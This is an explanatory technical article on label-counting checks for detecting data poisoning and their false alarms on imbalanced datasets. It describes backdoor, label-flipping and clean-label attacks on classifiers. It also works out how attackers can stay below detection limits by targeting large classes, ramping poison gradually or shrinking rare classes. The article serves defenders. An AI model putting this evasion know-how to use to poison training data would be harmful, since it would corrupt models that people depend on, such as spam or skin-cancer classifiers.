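# Label-distribution checks for detecting data poisoning, and their false positives on imbalanced datasets

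## What is data poisoning, and how does it change label counts?

Data poisoning is deliberate tampering with a machine-learning model's training data to change what the model learns. Some attacks change how often each label appears, so a defender can look for them by counting labels. Counting takes very little compute, but the results are easy to misread because many clean datasets are imbalanced and some attacks barely change the counts.

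The models at issue are classifiers, which assign each input, such as an email or a photograph, one label from a fixed list. A classifier learns from a training set, a collection of example inputs that each come with the label they should get. Strangers often supply these examples and labels. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes spammers who reported masses of spam to Gmail as "not spam" to try to skew its filter. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. A decade earlier, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues had shown that an attacker could make a spam filter called SpamBayes useless by controlling only 1% of its training messages. The share of all training examples that an attacker adds or alters, here 1%, is called the poisoning rate.

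### Label distributions and imbalance

A class is all the examples with the same label. If class k has n_k of the dataset's n examples, its share is n_k/n, and the list of these shares is the label distribution. A dataset has class imbalance when some classes are much bigger than others. The usual measure is the imbalance ratio ρ, the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest.

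One example is HAM10000, a collection of 10,015 magnified photographs of skin lesions that Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018), in *The HAM10000 dataset*, released for training diagnostic software. Ordinary moles, the largest of its seven classes, account for 6,705 images, about two thirds of the total. The other classes are melanomas (1,113), benign keratoses (1,099), basal cell carcinomas (514), actinic keratoses and related early cancers (327), vascular lesions (142) and a harmless growth called dermatofibroma (115). So ρ is 6,705/115, or about 58. This imbalance arose without tampering, because most of the images come from a Vienna clinic whose high-risk patients tend to have many moles. A ratio of 58 is not extreme, since Yuan (2026), in *Mini-batch Sampling Strategies for Long-Tailed Image Classification*, puts the ratios of real datasets between 10 and over 1,000.

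Since ρ depends on only two of the classes, it leaves out the shape of everything between them. Researchers mostly work with two shapes. In a long-tailed dataset the class sizes fall steadily, from a few big classes to many small ones. Yuan's experiments use a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, thinned out so that the largest class keeps 500 images and the smallest keeps 5. With K classes sorted by size, the rule is

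n_k = n_1 · ρ^(−(k−1)/(K−1)),

which here makes each class about 4.5% smaller than the one before. Nature produces long tails without any help. The wildlife collection iNaturalist 2018 covers 8,142 species with between 2 and 1,000 photographs each, by the count in *Class-Balanced Distillation for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (2021), so its ρ is 500.

In step imbalance, every class is one of two sizes, with no gradual decline between them. *A systematic study of the class imbalance problem in convolutional neural networks* (2017) defines it by the fraction of classes that are small and the ratio of the large size to the small size. The version that matters most for poisoning research has one large class and many small ones. Something close to it occurs naturally in language data, where datasets for tagging each word in a sentence often have one very large catch-all class for words of no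 interest. *A Survey of Methods for Addressing Class Imbalance* (2022) gives such datasets as a common case of step imbalance.

Step imbalance and a long tail can produce very different class shares even when ρ is the same. Suppose a dataset has ten classes, the largest with 5,000 examples and the smallest with 50, so that ρ is 100. Under step imbalance, the other eight classes also have 50 each, and the largest class holds 92% of the data. Under a long tail, class sizes decrease gradually from 5,000 to 50, so the total rises to about 12,400 and the largest class holds only 40%.

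### The attacks

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) groups poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal: to make the model worse at everything, to make it wrong about a few chosen inputs, or to plant a hidden trigger (a backdoor). For label counts, what the attacker changes matters more than the goal. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides attacks into those that alter labels, those that alter inputs, and those that alter both or add fabricated examples.

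**Label flipping** changes the labels of examples but not their content, so the attacker needs access only to the labels. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, tested the simplest version on 8,000 images of handwritten digits, giving randomly chosen images random wrong labels. With 20% of the labels wrong, the accuracy of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, fell from 90% to 83%. The accuracy of a random forest, which pools the votes of many decision trees, fell only from 94.75% to 94%. The US standards institute NIST (2025) likewise notes in its taxonomy of attacks that badly degrading a model by flipping labels may require poisoning a large percentage of the examples. An attacker who only wants the model to get a few particular inputs wrong can succeed with several poisoned examples.

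A **backdoor attack** trains a model to give a chosen label, the target class, whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, is present. In *BadNets* (2017), the paper that introduced the attack, the attacker wants the model to go wrong when the trigger appears but stay accurate on ordinary inputs, so that its owner doesn't reject it. The attacker copies some training images, adds the trigger to the copies, and gives them the target label, so the model learns to associate the trigger with the target class. In one experiment, the trigger was a yellow square the size of a sticky note and the target class was "speed limit". The model classified more than 90% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs, including a photograph of a real stop sign near the researchers' office with a real sticky note on it.

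That percentage is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that the poisoned model assigns to the target class. Researchers leave out inputs that already belonged to the target class, because they would inflate the rate. Khan and Abusaqer also tried a backdoor on their digits, with a small white square in the corner as the trigger and "zero" as the target. At a poisoning rate of 20%, the random forest kept an accuracy of 94.25% on clean images and classified every triggered digit as a zero.

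The extra target labels can come from new examples or from relabelling existing ones. *BadNets* added new examples, as did *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017), which needed only about 50 added photographs among some 600,000 to make a face-recognition model mistake people for someone else. Khan and Abusaqer instead stamped and relabelled existing images. *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also relabelled examples, but in imbalanced data, moving them from the small classes into the biggest one. Either way, a backdoor requires more access than label flipping, because the attacker has to manipulate inputs as well as labels during training and later present the trigger to the finished model.

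**Clean-label attacks** are poisoning attacks in which every tampered example keeps a label that looks correct. The term restricts the attacker's method but not the goal, so a backdoor can also be clean-label. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) built one by taking images from the target class, distorting them slightly to make them harder for the model to classify, and then adding the trigger. The distortion made the ordinary features less useful, so the model relied on the trigger. A person looking through the training set would see, for example, a picture of a bird labelled "bird". *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) uses "dirty-label" for the ordinary kind of backdoor, where the picture and the label disagree.

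An attacker might accept this disadvantage to avoid detection, or might have no choice. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform but antivirus software determines whether it is labeled malicious. Datasets gathered from the web are similarly exposed. *SAGE* (2026) describes earlier work showing that an attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images, by buying expired web domains that the dataset pointed to.

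### What happens to the counts

Suppose a small company trains a spam filter on 1,000 emails, 900 labeled "legitimate" and 100 labeled "spam". An attacker could change those totals.

| What the attacker does | Labelled legitimate | Labelled spam | Emails added or altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| Adds 20 emails labelled legitimate | 920 | 100 | 20 |
| Relabels 20 spam emails as legitimate | 920 | 80 | 20 |
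| Swaps 20 labels each way | 900 | 100 | 40 |
| Alters the content of 20 emails, labels kept (clean-label) | 900 | 100 | 20 |

Adding 20 emails and relabelling 20 both leave 920 emails marked legitimate, but relabelling is much easier to see because it also removes 20 emails from the small spam class. Relabelling lowers the spam share from 10% to 8% and raises the imbalance ratio from 9 to 11.5, while adding emails lowers the share only to 9.8% and raises the ratio only to 9.2.

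The swap has twice as many bad labels as any other row, but it doesn't change the totals because the two sets of flips cancel. The clean-label attack doesn't change the totals either, because it changes no labels, but this holds only when the attacker alters emails that were already in the set. Adding twenty new emails with truthful "legitimate" labels would still raise the "legitimate" count to 920.

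### Scoring a check

A check for poisoning can flag clean items and miss poisoned ones. Suppose the company's dataset now holds 1,020 emails, 20 of them planted, and a check that examines each email flags 66 emails in total.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 16 | 4 |
| Clean | 50 | 950 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of poisoned items that the check flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean items that it flags, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are poisoned, here 16 of 66, or about 24%. Even with a high TPR and a low FPR, about three in four flagged emails are clean, because so few emails were poisoned.

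These definitions use the word "items" because a check may flag a whole dataset, a class within it, or a single example. The same FPR means different things depending on which of these the check flags. If it flags datasets, an FPR of 5% means that it flags one clean dataset in twenty. If it flags examples, the company can expect to lose about 50 of every 1,000 good emails each time it runs the check. Lin and colleagues make a similar distinction between signals that come from the distribution, such as statistics for each class, and signals that come from how the model treats one example.

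A label-frequency check, which looks only at how many examples carry each label, works on the first two levels, so it can flag the company's dataset or the "legitimate" class in particular. It cannot pick the 20 planted emails out of the 920 in that class, because all 920 carry the same label. If the company threw out the flagged class, it would lose 900 good emails along with the 20 bad ones and have no legitimate mail left to train on. Even a correct alarm is therefore only a reason to examine the data with another tool.

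Label-distribution checks can detect poisoning because many attackers need a large number of examples with one label. Adding them should make that label too common, and a defender who knows how common it ought to be should be able to notice. In Khan and Abusaqer's backdoor experiment, the digit zero starts with about 800 of the 8,000 training images. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the attacker moves another 400 images into that class. At 20%, the attacker moves 1,600, which triples the class and shrinks every other one.

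## How does a label-frequency check work, and how small a change can it detect?

A label-frequency check compares how common each label is with how common it should be. In Khan and Abusaqer's digits, the expected frequency is obvious because a clean set has about the same number of each digit. For other datasets, the defender can estimate it from the other classes in the same dataset or from a baseline. A baseline is a label distribution that the defender believes to be clean, such as that of last month's data or of a set that trusted staff labelled.

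### Comparing classes with each other

The simplest test divides the size of each class by the median class size, which is the middle value when the sizes are in order:

r_k = n_k / median(n_1, …, n_K).

A class with r_k = 3 is three times the median class size. The defender picks a limit, such as 2, and investigates any class above it. This ratio ignores how much class sizes usually vary. A class 1.5 times the median is very unusual if all the others are within a few per cent of each other, but ordinary if sizes often differ by a factor of two.

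The robust z-score allows for this by measuring each class's distance from the median in units of a typical distance:

M_k = 0.6745 · (n_k − median) / MAD.

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median of the distances between the class sizes and their median. The constant 0.6745 puts the score on roughly the same scale as an ordinary z-score (distance from the mean, divided by the standard deviation) when the sizes follow a bell curve. A common rule from Iglewicz and Hoaglin's *How to Detect and Handle Outliers* treats a value as an outlier if its score is above 3.5 or below −3.5.

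Suppose ten clean classes have 780, 785, 790, 795, 800, 800, 805, 810, 815 and 820 images, and an attacker adds 400 images to one of the classes of 800. The median is now 802.5 and the MAD is 12.5. The enlarged class has a ratio of only 1.5, but its robust z-score is about 21, far over the limit.

An ordinary z-score with the usual limit of 3 would miss this attack. The enlarged class scores only 2.83 because it inflates the standard deviation that the formula divides by. The largest possible z-score among K values is (K−1)/√K, so no class out of ten can score above 2.85, even if the attacker adds a million images. The robust version works better because the median and the MAD barely move when one class grows.

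The robust score also fails in some simple cases. With only two classes, as in a spam filter, the median is halfway between the two class sizes, so the scores are always 0.6745 and −0.6745. The ratio to the median also can't reach 2. If more than half of the classes have exactly the same size, as in many benchmark datasets, the MAD is zero and the formula divides by zero.

All of these tests also assume that clean classes are about the same size, which isn't true of skewed data.

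### Comparing a dataset with a baseline

A baseline removes the need for that assumption. Let p_k be the baseline share of class k, and let q_k = n_k/N be its share in a new dataset of N examples. Four statistics are in common use.

The **chi-square statistic** compares the number of examples in each class with the number that the baseline predicts:

X² = Σ (n_k − N·p_k)² / (N·p_k).

A chi-squared test checks whether the label counts differ from the expected counts by more than chance would produce. With two classes, the test statistic, X², exceeds 3.84 by chance in 5% of clean datasets, so a defender who sets the limit there accepts a 5% false positive rate. With ten classes, the limit for the same rate is 16.9.

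The **largest change in any share**, which software manuals call the L-infinity distance, is the easiest to interpret:

L∞ = max |q_k − p_k|.

A value of 0.02 means that the largest change in any class's share is two percentage points, up or down.

The **Kullback–Leibler divergence** (KL) comes from information theory:

KL = Σ q_k · ln(q_k / p_k).

KL divergence compares how common each label is in the new data with how common it was before. It takes the logarithm of that ratio for each new example's label and averages the results. It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they differ more.

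The **population stability index** (PSI) comes from credit scoring, where lenders use it to see whether their applicants have changed:

PSI = Σ (q_k − p_k) · ln(q_k / p_k).

The population stability index (PSI) multiplies the change in each class's share by the logarithm of the ratio of the new share to the old one, then sums the results over all classes. It equals the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the baseline to the new data plus the KL divergence in the other direction. Both KL and PSI become infinite if a label appears that the baseline lacks, so people usually add a small number to every count first.

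To see how the four differ, suppose the spam-filter company knows that 90% of its mail is legitimate, and a new batch turns out to be 92% legitimate. The results depend on how big the batch is.

| Emails in the batch | Chi-square | Largest change | KL | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.0024 | 0.0049 |
| 1,000 | 4.4 | 0.02 | 0.0024 | 0.0049 |
| 100,000 | 444 | 0.02 | 0.0024 | 0.0049 |

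Only the chi-square statistic accounts for batch size. A two-point change is well within chance among 100 emails, slightly over the 5% limit among 1,000, and very unlikely to be due to chance among 100,000. The other three measure how large the change is, not whether chance could explain it. For small changes, they are closely related to chi-square, with PSI roughly X²/N and KL roughly half that.

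The statistics also differ in how much weight they give small classes, which the table doesn't show. Both shares moved by two points, so they count equally in the largest-change measure. But the spam class contributes about nine tenths of the PSI, because a drop from 10% to 8% is proportionally much larger than a rise from 90% to 92%.

Engineers disagree about whether allowing for the batch size is an advantage. NannyML's *Choosing Univariate Drift Detection Methods* lists false positives as a weakness of chi-square, because the result depends on the sample size. With millions of examples, even a harmless change of a tenth of a point will trigger an alert. For Google's own systems, Breck, Polyzotis and colleagues preferred a limit on the largest change in any share to either chi-square or KL, as they explain in *Data Infrastructure for Machine Learning*. Such a limit makes sense for checking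 whether the data have changed enough to harm a model, but it is less useful for detecting an attacker, who may need to change very little.

### How many poisoned examples does it take?

The best case for the defender is one in which the clean share p of the target class is known exactly and the clean examples are independent draws, like balls from a very large urn. Suppose an attacker then injects examples that all carry the target label, so that they make up a fraction ε of the N examples in the final dataset. The remaining fraction, 1 − ε, is clean, and a share p of it has the target label. The new share of the target class is

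ε + (1 − ε)p = p + ε(1 − p).

So the share rises by ε(1 − p), which is slightly less than ε because some of the clean examples that the poison displaces would also have had the target label.

The defender has to tell this rise apart from chance. The standard error, which is the typical amount by which a share varies by chance among N independent examples, is √(p(1 − p)/N). Dividing the rise by the standard error gives

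z = ε · √(N(1 − p)/p).

A common limit is z = 3, which a clean class exceeds by chance about once in 740 datasets. For a dataset of 50,000 examples and a class that should hold 10% of them, the square root is about 671, so z reaches 3 at a poisoning rate of 3/671, or about 0.45%, which is 224 examples. Here are the results for some other datasets.

| Examples in the dataset | Clean share of the target class | Poisoning rate at which z = 3 | Poisoned examples |
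|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 3.2% | 32 |
| 8,000 | 10% | 1.1% | 90 |
| 50,000 | 10% | 0.45% | 224 |
| 5,000,000 | 10% | 0.045% | 2,237 |
| 50,000 | 0.1% | 0.042% | 22 |

Under these conditions the check is sensitive. Khan and Abusaqer's backdoor, at a poisoning rate of 5%, gives a z of about 15, so a defender who knew that zeros should make up a tenth of the data would easily detect the change. Relabelling causes a slightly larger change than injection because it raises the share by the full ε.

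When the dataset size N grows 100-fold, the smallest detectable poisoning rate falls by a factor of ten, but the smallest detectable number of poisoned examples rises by a factor of ten. A backdoor attacker who needs only a fixed number of poisoned examples therefore becomes harder to detect as the dataset grows.

The target class matters as much. Suppose a hospital knew that the class shares in HAM10000, a skin-lesion collection, exactly matched those of its patients, and checked a new set of the same size. An attacker could add about 33 images to the smallest class, dermatofibroma, before z reached 3, but about 428 to the largest, ordinary moles. Chance variation is larger in absolute terms in a big class, so more added images can go unnoticed. An attacker who wants a cancer to pass as a harmless mole would therefore be targeting the class where the check is least sensitive.

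An attack that brings z to 3 on average is caught only about half the time, because chance is as likely to lower the count as to raise it. For the same limit to catch an attack about 98% of the time, the attack must bring z to 5 on average. In the 50,000-example dataset, that takes 373 poisoned examples instead of 224.

Testing many classes also produces more false alarms. One clean class in 740 exceeds the limit, so a clean dataset with 100 classes has roughly a one-in-eight chance of at least one false alarm. Raising the limit to 3.7 reduces this chance to about 1%, but lets the attacker hide about a quarter more examples. A single chi-square test over all the classes avoids the multiple testing, but it is slightly weaker against an attacker who picks one label because it adds up the chance variation in every class. With ten equal classes and 50,000 examples, it needs roughly 265 poisoned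 examples to detect an attack as reliably as the class-by-class test does with 224, at the same overall false positive rate.

Very rare classes need a different calculation, because the formula for z assumes that chance variation follows a bell curve, which fits small counts poorly. Some species in iNaturalist have only two photographs. If a class should have two examples on average, the z = 3 rule flags it at seven. Chance alone produces seven or more about once in 220 datasets, over three times as often as it would under a bell curve. The defender can instead calculate the exact probability of each count, which raises the limit to eight.

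The biggest adjustment concerns p itself. In practice the defender only estimates it, and it can change for innocent reasons.

### Tools and official guidance

Software for checking label counts already exists, though its makers mostly designed it to catch accidental errors. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) argues that errors in the input data can cancel out any gain from better algorithms, and such tools aim to catch those errors before training. One of the best known is TensorFlow Data Validation, a free library for Google's TensorFlow software. Its drift check compares successive batches of data, such as one day's with the next, and warns the user if the share of any value of a categorical feature changes by more than a set limit. A label is a categorical feature, so the same check applies to it, and TensorFlow's guide to the library advises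 users to validate labels during training.

The guide leaves users to set the limit through experiment and knowledge of the subject. Google also offers the comparison in its BigQuery database, where the default limit is 0.3, according to Google Cloud's *The ML.TFDV_VALIDATE function*. A class therefore has to gain or lose 30 percentage points before the user gets a warning. If the class normally holds 10% of the data, an attacker could supply up to a third of the training set without reaching the limit.

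The usual limits for PSI aren't much better for this purpose. Lenders conventionally treat a PSI under 0.10 as no change and a PSI over 0.25 as a serious change, whatever the sample size. When examples are injected into a class with a clean share of 10%, PSI reaches 0.10 only at a poisoning rate of about 12.5%, and 0.25 at about 21%. In a dataset of 50,000, the ideal test can detect a far lower poisoning rate for the same class.

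| Limit | Poisoning rate needed to reach it |
|---|---|
| z = 3 | 0.45% |
| PSI = 0.10 | 12.5% |
| PSI = 0.25 | 21% |
| Largest change = 0.3 | 33% |

A defender who keeps these tools' default settings gets a check many times less sensitive than is mathematically possible. The default limits are loose because data change all the time without an attacker, and a limit of half a percentage point would set off constant alarms in many systems.

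Several companies nonetheless recommend monitoring data distributions to defend against poisoning. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), in *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, told Microsoft's security reviewers to measure the variation in training data daily and set up alerts for changes. Amazon's cloud guidance, *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats*, similarly describes departures from established patterns as possible early warning signs of tampering. Neither document specifies which statistic to use or how large a change should count as a warning. InfoQ's *Understanding ML Model Poisoning* (2026), an article for software engineers, names a more specific signal, drift in the label distribution, which can sometimes reveal poisoning. It also recommends TensorFlow Data Validation, but calls such statistical signals only a first line of defence.

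In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and several partners issued joint guidance on protecting AI data, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) also published. The guidance recommends looking for poisoned samples through "integrity checks, statistical deviation, or pattern recognition" but doesn't specify which statistics to use. It also advises that gradual changes are more likely to be innocent drift, while abrupt, dramatic ones are more likely to be an attack.

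This rule is a reasonable first guess but can fail in both directions. The guidance's list of innocent causes includes a company merger and a data supplier switching from miles to kilometres, either of which could change the data overnight. A patient attacker can also make the change gradual. For example, a system might receive 50,000 new examples a day, with a target class that normally holds 10% of them. If the attacker raises the poisoning rate by 0.2 percentage points a day, each day differs from the one before by only about one standard error, which looks like chance. After ten days the poisoning rate is 2%, and the target class's share is 13 standard errors above its original level. A defender will easily see this by comparing each day with a fixed baseline, but will probably miss it by comparing each day only with the previous one.

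NIST's taxonomy of attacks, also from 2025, doesn't list label counting among its defences against poisoning. The data sanitisation methods it lists look for individual examples that differ from the rest, or that make the model worse when added to its training set. According to NIST, sanitisation works better when the attacker controls a fairly large part of the data and less well against stealthy attacks. The same is true of counting labels. The four detectors documented in the *art.defences.detector.poison* module of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a widely used open-source library, examine a model's activations, its accuracy or the source of the data rather than simply counting labels.

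This guidance contains little about class imbalance. The joint agencies' document warns that unrepresentative data can bias a model, and NIST's chapter on poisoning discusses the limits of many defences, but neither cautions that a clean, imbalanced dataset may look like a poisoned one. The Alan Turing Institute's *Data Poisoning Detection* comes closer, noting that detection methods can throw out "legitimate but unusual training examples" and make the training data less diverse. TensorFlow's guide, which was written for finding bugs rather than attacks, is the most direct. It says that one value can naturally predominate in a feature, and describes only a feature that always has the same value as suspicious.

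## Why do clean but imbalanced datasets look poisoned?

Without a baseline, a defender can only compare the classes with one another, and a naturally large class looks like one that an attacker has enlarged. In 2017, Chen and colleagues considered how someone might detect their own face-recognition backdoors. They judged that measuring the label distribution would be ineffective because some people in their clean dataset already had far more images than others.

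The dataset had about 600,000 images of 1,283 people, an average of roughly 468 each. It was still highly skewed after Chen and colleagues dropped anyone with fewer than 100 images. The images are video frames from a public collection, and Tel Aviv University's *YouTube Faces* describes how they were collected. The collectors searched YouTube for each person's name, downloaded the top six results and split the videos into frames at 24 per second. After they removed unsuitable clips, 591 people had one video and only eight had six. The clips ranged from 48 to 6,070 frames. The number of images a person has therefore depends mostly on how long they were on camera, and the person in the longest clip has about 13 times the average.

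The attacks were tiny by comparison. In one, Chen and colleagues added five slightly altered copies of one photograph, labelled as someone else, and the model made the intended mistake every time in all ten trials. In another, they added 57 photographs, equivalent to less than two and a half seconds of video at 24 frames per second, with purple sunglasses pasted on. The model then identified about 90% of faces with those sunglasses as the target person.

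Chen and colleagues argued from the skew alone and reported no formal test of the counts. A rough calculation suggests they could have made a stronger case. If the dataset had no skew and each image were equally likely to show any of the 1,283 people, class sizes would still vary by chance, with a standard error of about 22 images. Adding 57 images would move a class by 2.6 standard errors, and adding five would move it by 0.2, so neither attack would typically reach the limit of z = 3. In the real dataset, images come in whole clips averaging 181 frames, so one extra clip changes a person's count about three times as much as the larger attack does.

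### An example with ten classes

The test goes wrong, for example, on a small long-tailed dataset with ten classes. The largest class has 5,000 images, the smallest has 50, and each class is about 40% smaller than the next largest. The median class size is 516. The robust z-score divides each class's distance from the median by the scaled median absolute deviation, which is about 666 here. An attacker then adds 100 poisoned images to the smallest class, tripling its size.

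| Clean size | Score when clean | Size after the attack | Score after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 6.7 | 5,000 | 7.5 |
| 2,997 | 3.7 | 2,997 | 4.1 |
| 1,796 | 1.9 | 1,796 | 2.1 |
| 1,077 | 0.8 | 1,077 | 0.9 |
| 645 | 0.2 | 645 | 0.2 |
| 387 | −0.2 | 387 | −0.2 |
| 232 | −0.4 | 232 | −0.5 |
| 139 | −0.6 | 139 | −0.6 |
| 83 | −0.6 | 83 | −0.7 |
| 50 | −0.7 | 150 | −0.6 |

With the usual limit of 3.5, the test flags the two largest classes even before the attack. After the attack, it flags the same two with higher scores, while the poisoned class has moved closer to the median and looks more ordinary. A defender who deleted the flagged classes would lose 7,997 clean images, nearly two thirds of the dataset, and keep all 100 poisoned ones.

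The other statistics are no more reliable. A limit of twice the median flags the four largest classes in the clean dataset. If the defender expects classes of equal size, the chi-square statistic for the clean dataset is about 19,043, against a 5% limit of 16.9. The poison makes the dataset more balanced, so after the attack the chi-square statistic falls to about 18,708 and the imbalance ratio falls from 100 to 60.

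An attacker can add many images to a small class without being flagged. In this dataset, they could add about 4,700 images to the class of 50 before its robust z-score passed 3.5. The check flags the largest class whether or not anyone has poisoned it, so a flag on that class isn't evidence of an attack.

Attacks that shrink a small class are even harder to see. If an attacker removed the smallest class completely, its score would be only −0.7, so this test could never flag it for being too small. Yet removing a few labels from a rare class can do serious damage. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), relabelling 48 trucks as cars, or 0.5% of the training examples, led a vehicle classifier to mistake about 96% of trucks for cars. The attack only lowered trucks' share of the data from about 3% to about 2.5%, a change that is hard to spot in the class counts. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%, because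 trucks were so rare that misclassifying all of them could lower it by at most about three percentage points.

A defender can remove the false alarms by first taking logarithms of the class sizes, which are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale in this kind of long tail. The largest clean class then scores only 1.2, but the attacker could add more than 600,000 images to the smallest class before its score reached 3.5.

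A more sophisticated formula won't fix this. Sorted by size, the classes in the poisoned dataset have 5,000, 2,997, 1,796 and so on down to 232, 150, 139 and 83 examples, which is a plausible long tail. A test that uses only these counts can't detect that the class with 150 examples should have 50.

Counting labels can help when it is limited to examples that another method has already flagged. *DataElixir* (2023), a defence against backdoors, first collects suspect examples, then looks for a label that stands out among them, partly by counting them and partly by measuring how mixed the associated labels are. The counting could still go wrong on imbalanced data. Suppose a filter caught all 100 poisoned images in the ten-class dataset but also wrongly flagged 5% of the clean ones. The largest class would have 250 suspects and the poisoned class about 102, so the robust z-score would again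 flag the largest class (3.7) and pass the poisoned one (1.1). Dividing each count by class size would reverse the result, because about 68% of the poisoned class would be suspect, compared with only 5% of every other class.

### The same mistake in trained models

Some detectors examine the trained model, rather than the label counts, for signs that it favours one class. *MM-BD* (2022) describes a detector that measures, for each class, the largest margin by which the model can be made to score that class above all others. A backdoor tends to make this margin abnormally large for the target class. Imbalance can do the same, because a model trained on far more examples of one class may become overconfident about it.

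To test this, the researchers trained clean models on ten classes of small photographs, keeping nine classes at 1,000 images each and enlarging the tenth, trucks. The detector passed the clean models when the imbalance was moderate but flagged them when it was severe. The researchers also poisoned a dataset in which every class had exactly 4,000 images. The detector caught that backdoor easily, with a p-value (the probability of so extreme a result by chance) of 2.7 in ten million. The detector can therefore find a backdoor without any class imbalance, though severe imbalance can produce a similar signal. A label count would have found nothing wrong with the balanced, poisoned dataset.

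*Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) reports a newer detector whose results stayed the same as imbalance increased. But it also calls training impractical when one class is more than twice the size of the others, because accuracy suffers. I'd be wary of relying on that result for real data, because people train on much more imbalanced datasets. In the skin-lesion collection HAM10000, for example, the largest class is six times the size of the second largest.

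Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern across backdoor defences that rely on class-level statistics. Large classes dominate the estimates, and the signals from small classes are so noisy that a defence can miss a trigger.

### Testing many classes at once

False alarms also arise by chance, even without skew, and their number grows with the number of classes tested. If a defender tests 1,283 clean classes at a 5% false positive rate each, the check will flag about 64 of them.

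The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false positive rate by the number of tests. For an overall rate of 5%, each of the 1,283 classes gets a rate of about 0.004%. If we test only for classes that are too large, the limit on z rises from 1.64 to 3.95. The table shows how much less sensitive this makes the check on the imaginary, perfectly balanced version of the face dataset.

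| | No correction | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| Extra images that reach the limit | 36 | 85 |
| Chance of catching 57 added images | 84% | 9% |
| Clean classes flagged, on average | 64 | 0.05 |

Without the correction, the defender would probably catch the sunglasses attack, but the target would be one of about 65 names on the list. The correction would usually leave the list empty.

A Bonferroni correction reduces sensitivity less when there are fewer tests. Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2017), in *Hypothesis Testing for High-Dimensional Multinomials*, saw only a slight loss when they applied the correction to a procedure that combines two tests.

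A less strict option is to control the false-discovery rate, the expected share of flagged classes that are clean. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, ranks the classes from lowest to highest p-value and sets a looser limit for each successive class. With a target rate of 5%, the limit for the k-th of the 1,283 classes is k × 0.05/1,283. The procedure finds the last class whose p-value is below its limit, then flags that class and every class ranked before it.

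This helps if an attacker has poisoned many classes. If 100 classes were each 57 images too large, the procedure would detect about 37 of them, compared with about 9 under Bonferroni. But a typical backdoor has one target class. With k = 1, the limit is 0.05/1,283, the same as under Bonferroni, so the defender gains almost nothing.

Neither correction deals with imbalance, because both address only false alarms caused by chance. In the ten-class dataset, the largest class is about 112 standard errors above an equal share, so it would fail the check at any reasonable limit.

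### Classes with very small expected counts

Like the z = 3 rule, the chi-square test is unreliable for rare classes, because both take their cutoffs from smooth curves that fit small counts poorly.

MIT's course notes *Class Imbalance, Outliers, and Distribution Shift* give 0.2% as a possible share of card transactions that are fraudulent. At that rate, a batch of 50 transactions should contain 0.1 frauds on average. A single fraud raises the chi-square statistic to about 8.1, above the published 1% limit of 6.63. But about 9.5% of clean batches contain at least one fraud, so a defender who expected a false positive rate of 1% would get nearly ten times as many false alarms.

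More classes make the problem harder to judge by eye. *Goodness of fit statistics for sparse contingency tables* (2010) describes simulations that spread 400 items over 100 categories. In one set-up, 20 of the categories had an expected count of 0.08. The published 5% limit for 100 categories is 123.22, but in some groups of simulated samples, 5% of the samples exceeded a far higher value.

The remedy is again an exact test, which calculates exact probabilities. This is easy for a single class but soon becomes impractical for a whole dataset, because the number of possible outcomes grows rapidly. A hundred examples can fall into five classes in about 4.6 million ways, and into ten classes in about 4.3 trillion. Resin (2020), in *A Simple Algorithm for Exact Multinomial Tests*, gives a method that avoids checking most of these outcomes, but it still suits only a small number of classes. *Zero-disparity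 Distribution Synthesis* (2025) offers a faster exact calculation when every class has the same expected size.

For larger problems, a defender can estimate the p-value by simulation. *An introduction to how chi-square and classical exact tests often wildly misreport* (Perkins, Tygert and Ward, 2012) recommends generating many artificial datasets from the expected distribution, calculating the statistic for each, and counting how many reach the observed value. With 10,000 artificial datasets, an estimated p-value of 5% has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points.

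A chi-square test with the right false positive rate can still miss real changes. It divides by each class's expected count, so random variation in very rare classes can hide a real change in a common one. Perkins and colleagues found that this weakened the test even when every class had an expected count of at least five. They preferred to use the root-mean-square difference between observed and expected shares, which doesn't divide by expected counts, alongside a likelihood-ratio test.

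Balakrishnan and Wasserman found the same weakness in simulations with 400 items and 1,000 categories with long-tailed expected sizes. When they enlarged the two biggest categories, much as an attacker might, the chi-square test could perform very poorly. A modified version that never divides by a share smaller than 1/1,000 did much better.

All these methods still need the right expected counts. If the defender wrongly expects the ten classes to be equal in size, an exact test will reject the clean dataset just as strongly as a chi-square test does.

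### How often is an alarm right?

In the spam-filter example, about three in four flagged emails were clean because so few were poisoned. The same thing can happen to a check that flags whole datasets. If a share π of datasets are poisoned, its precision is

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR).

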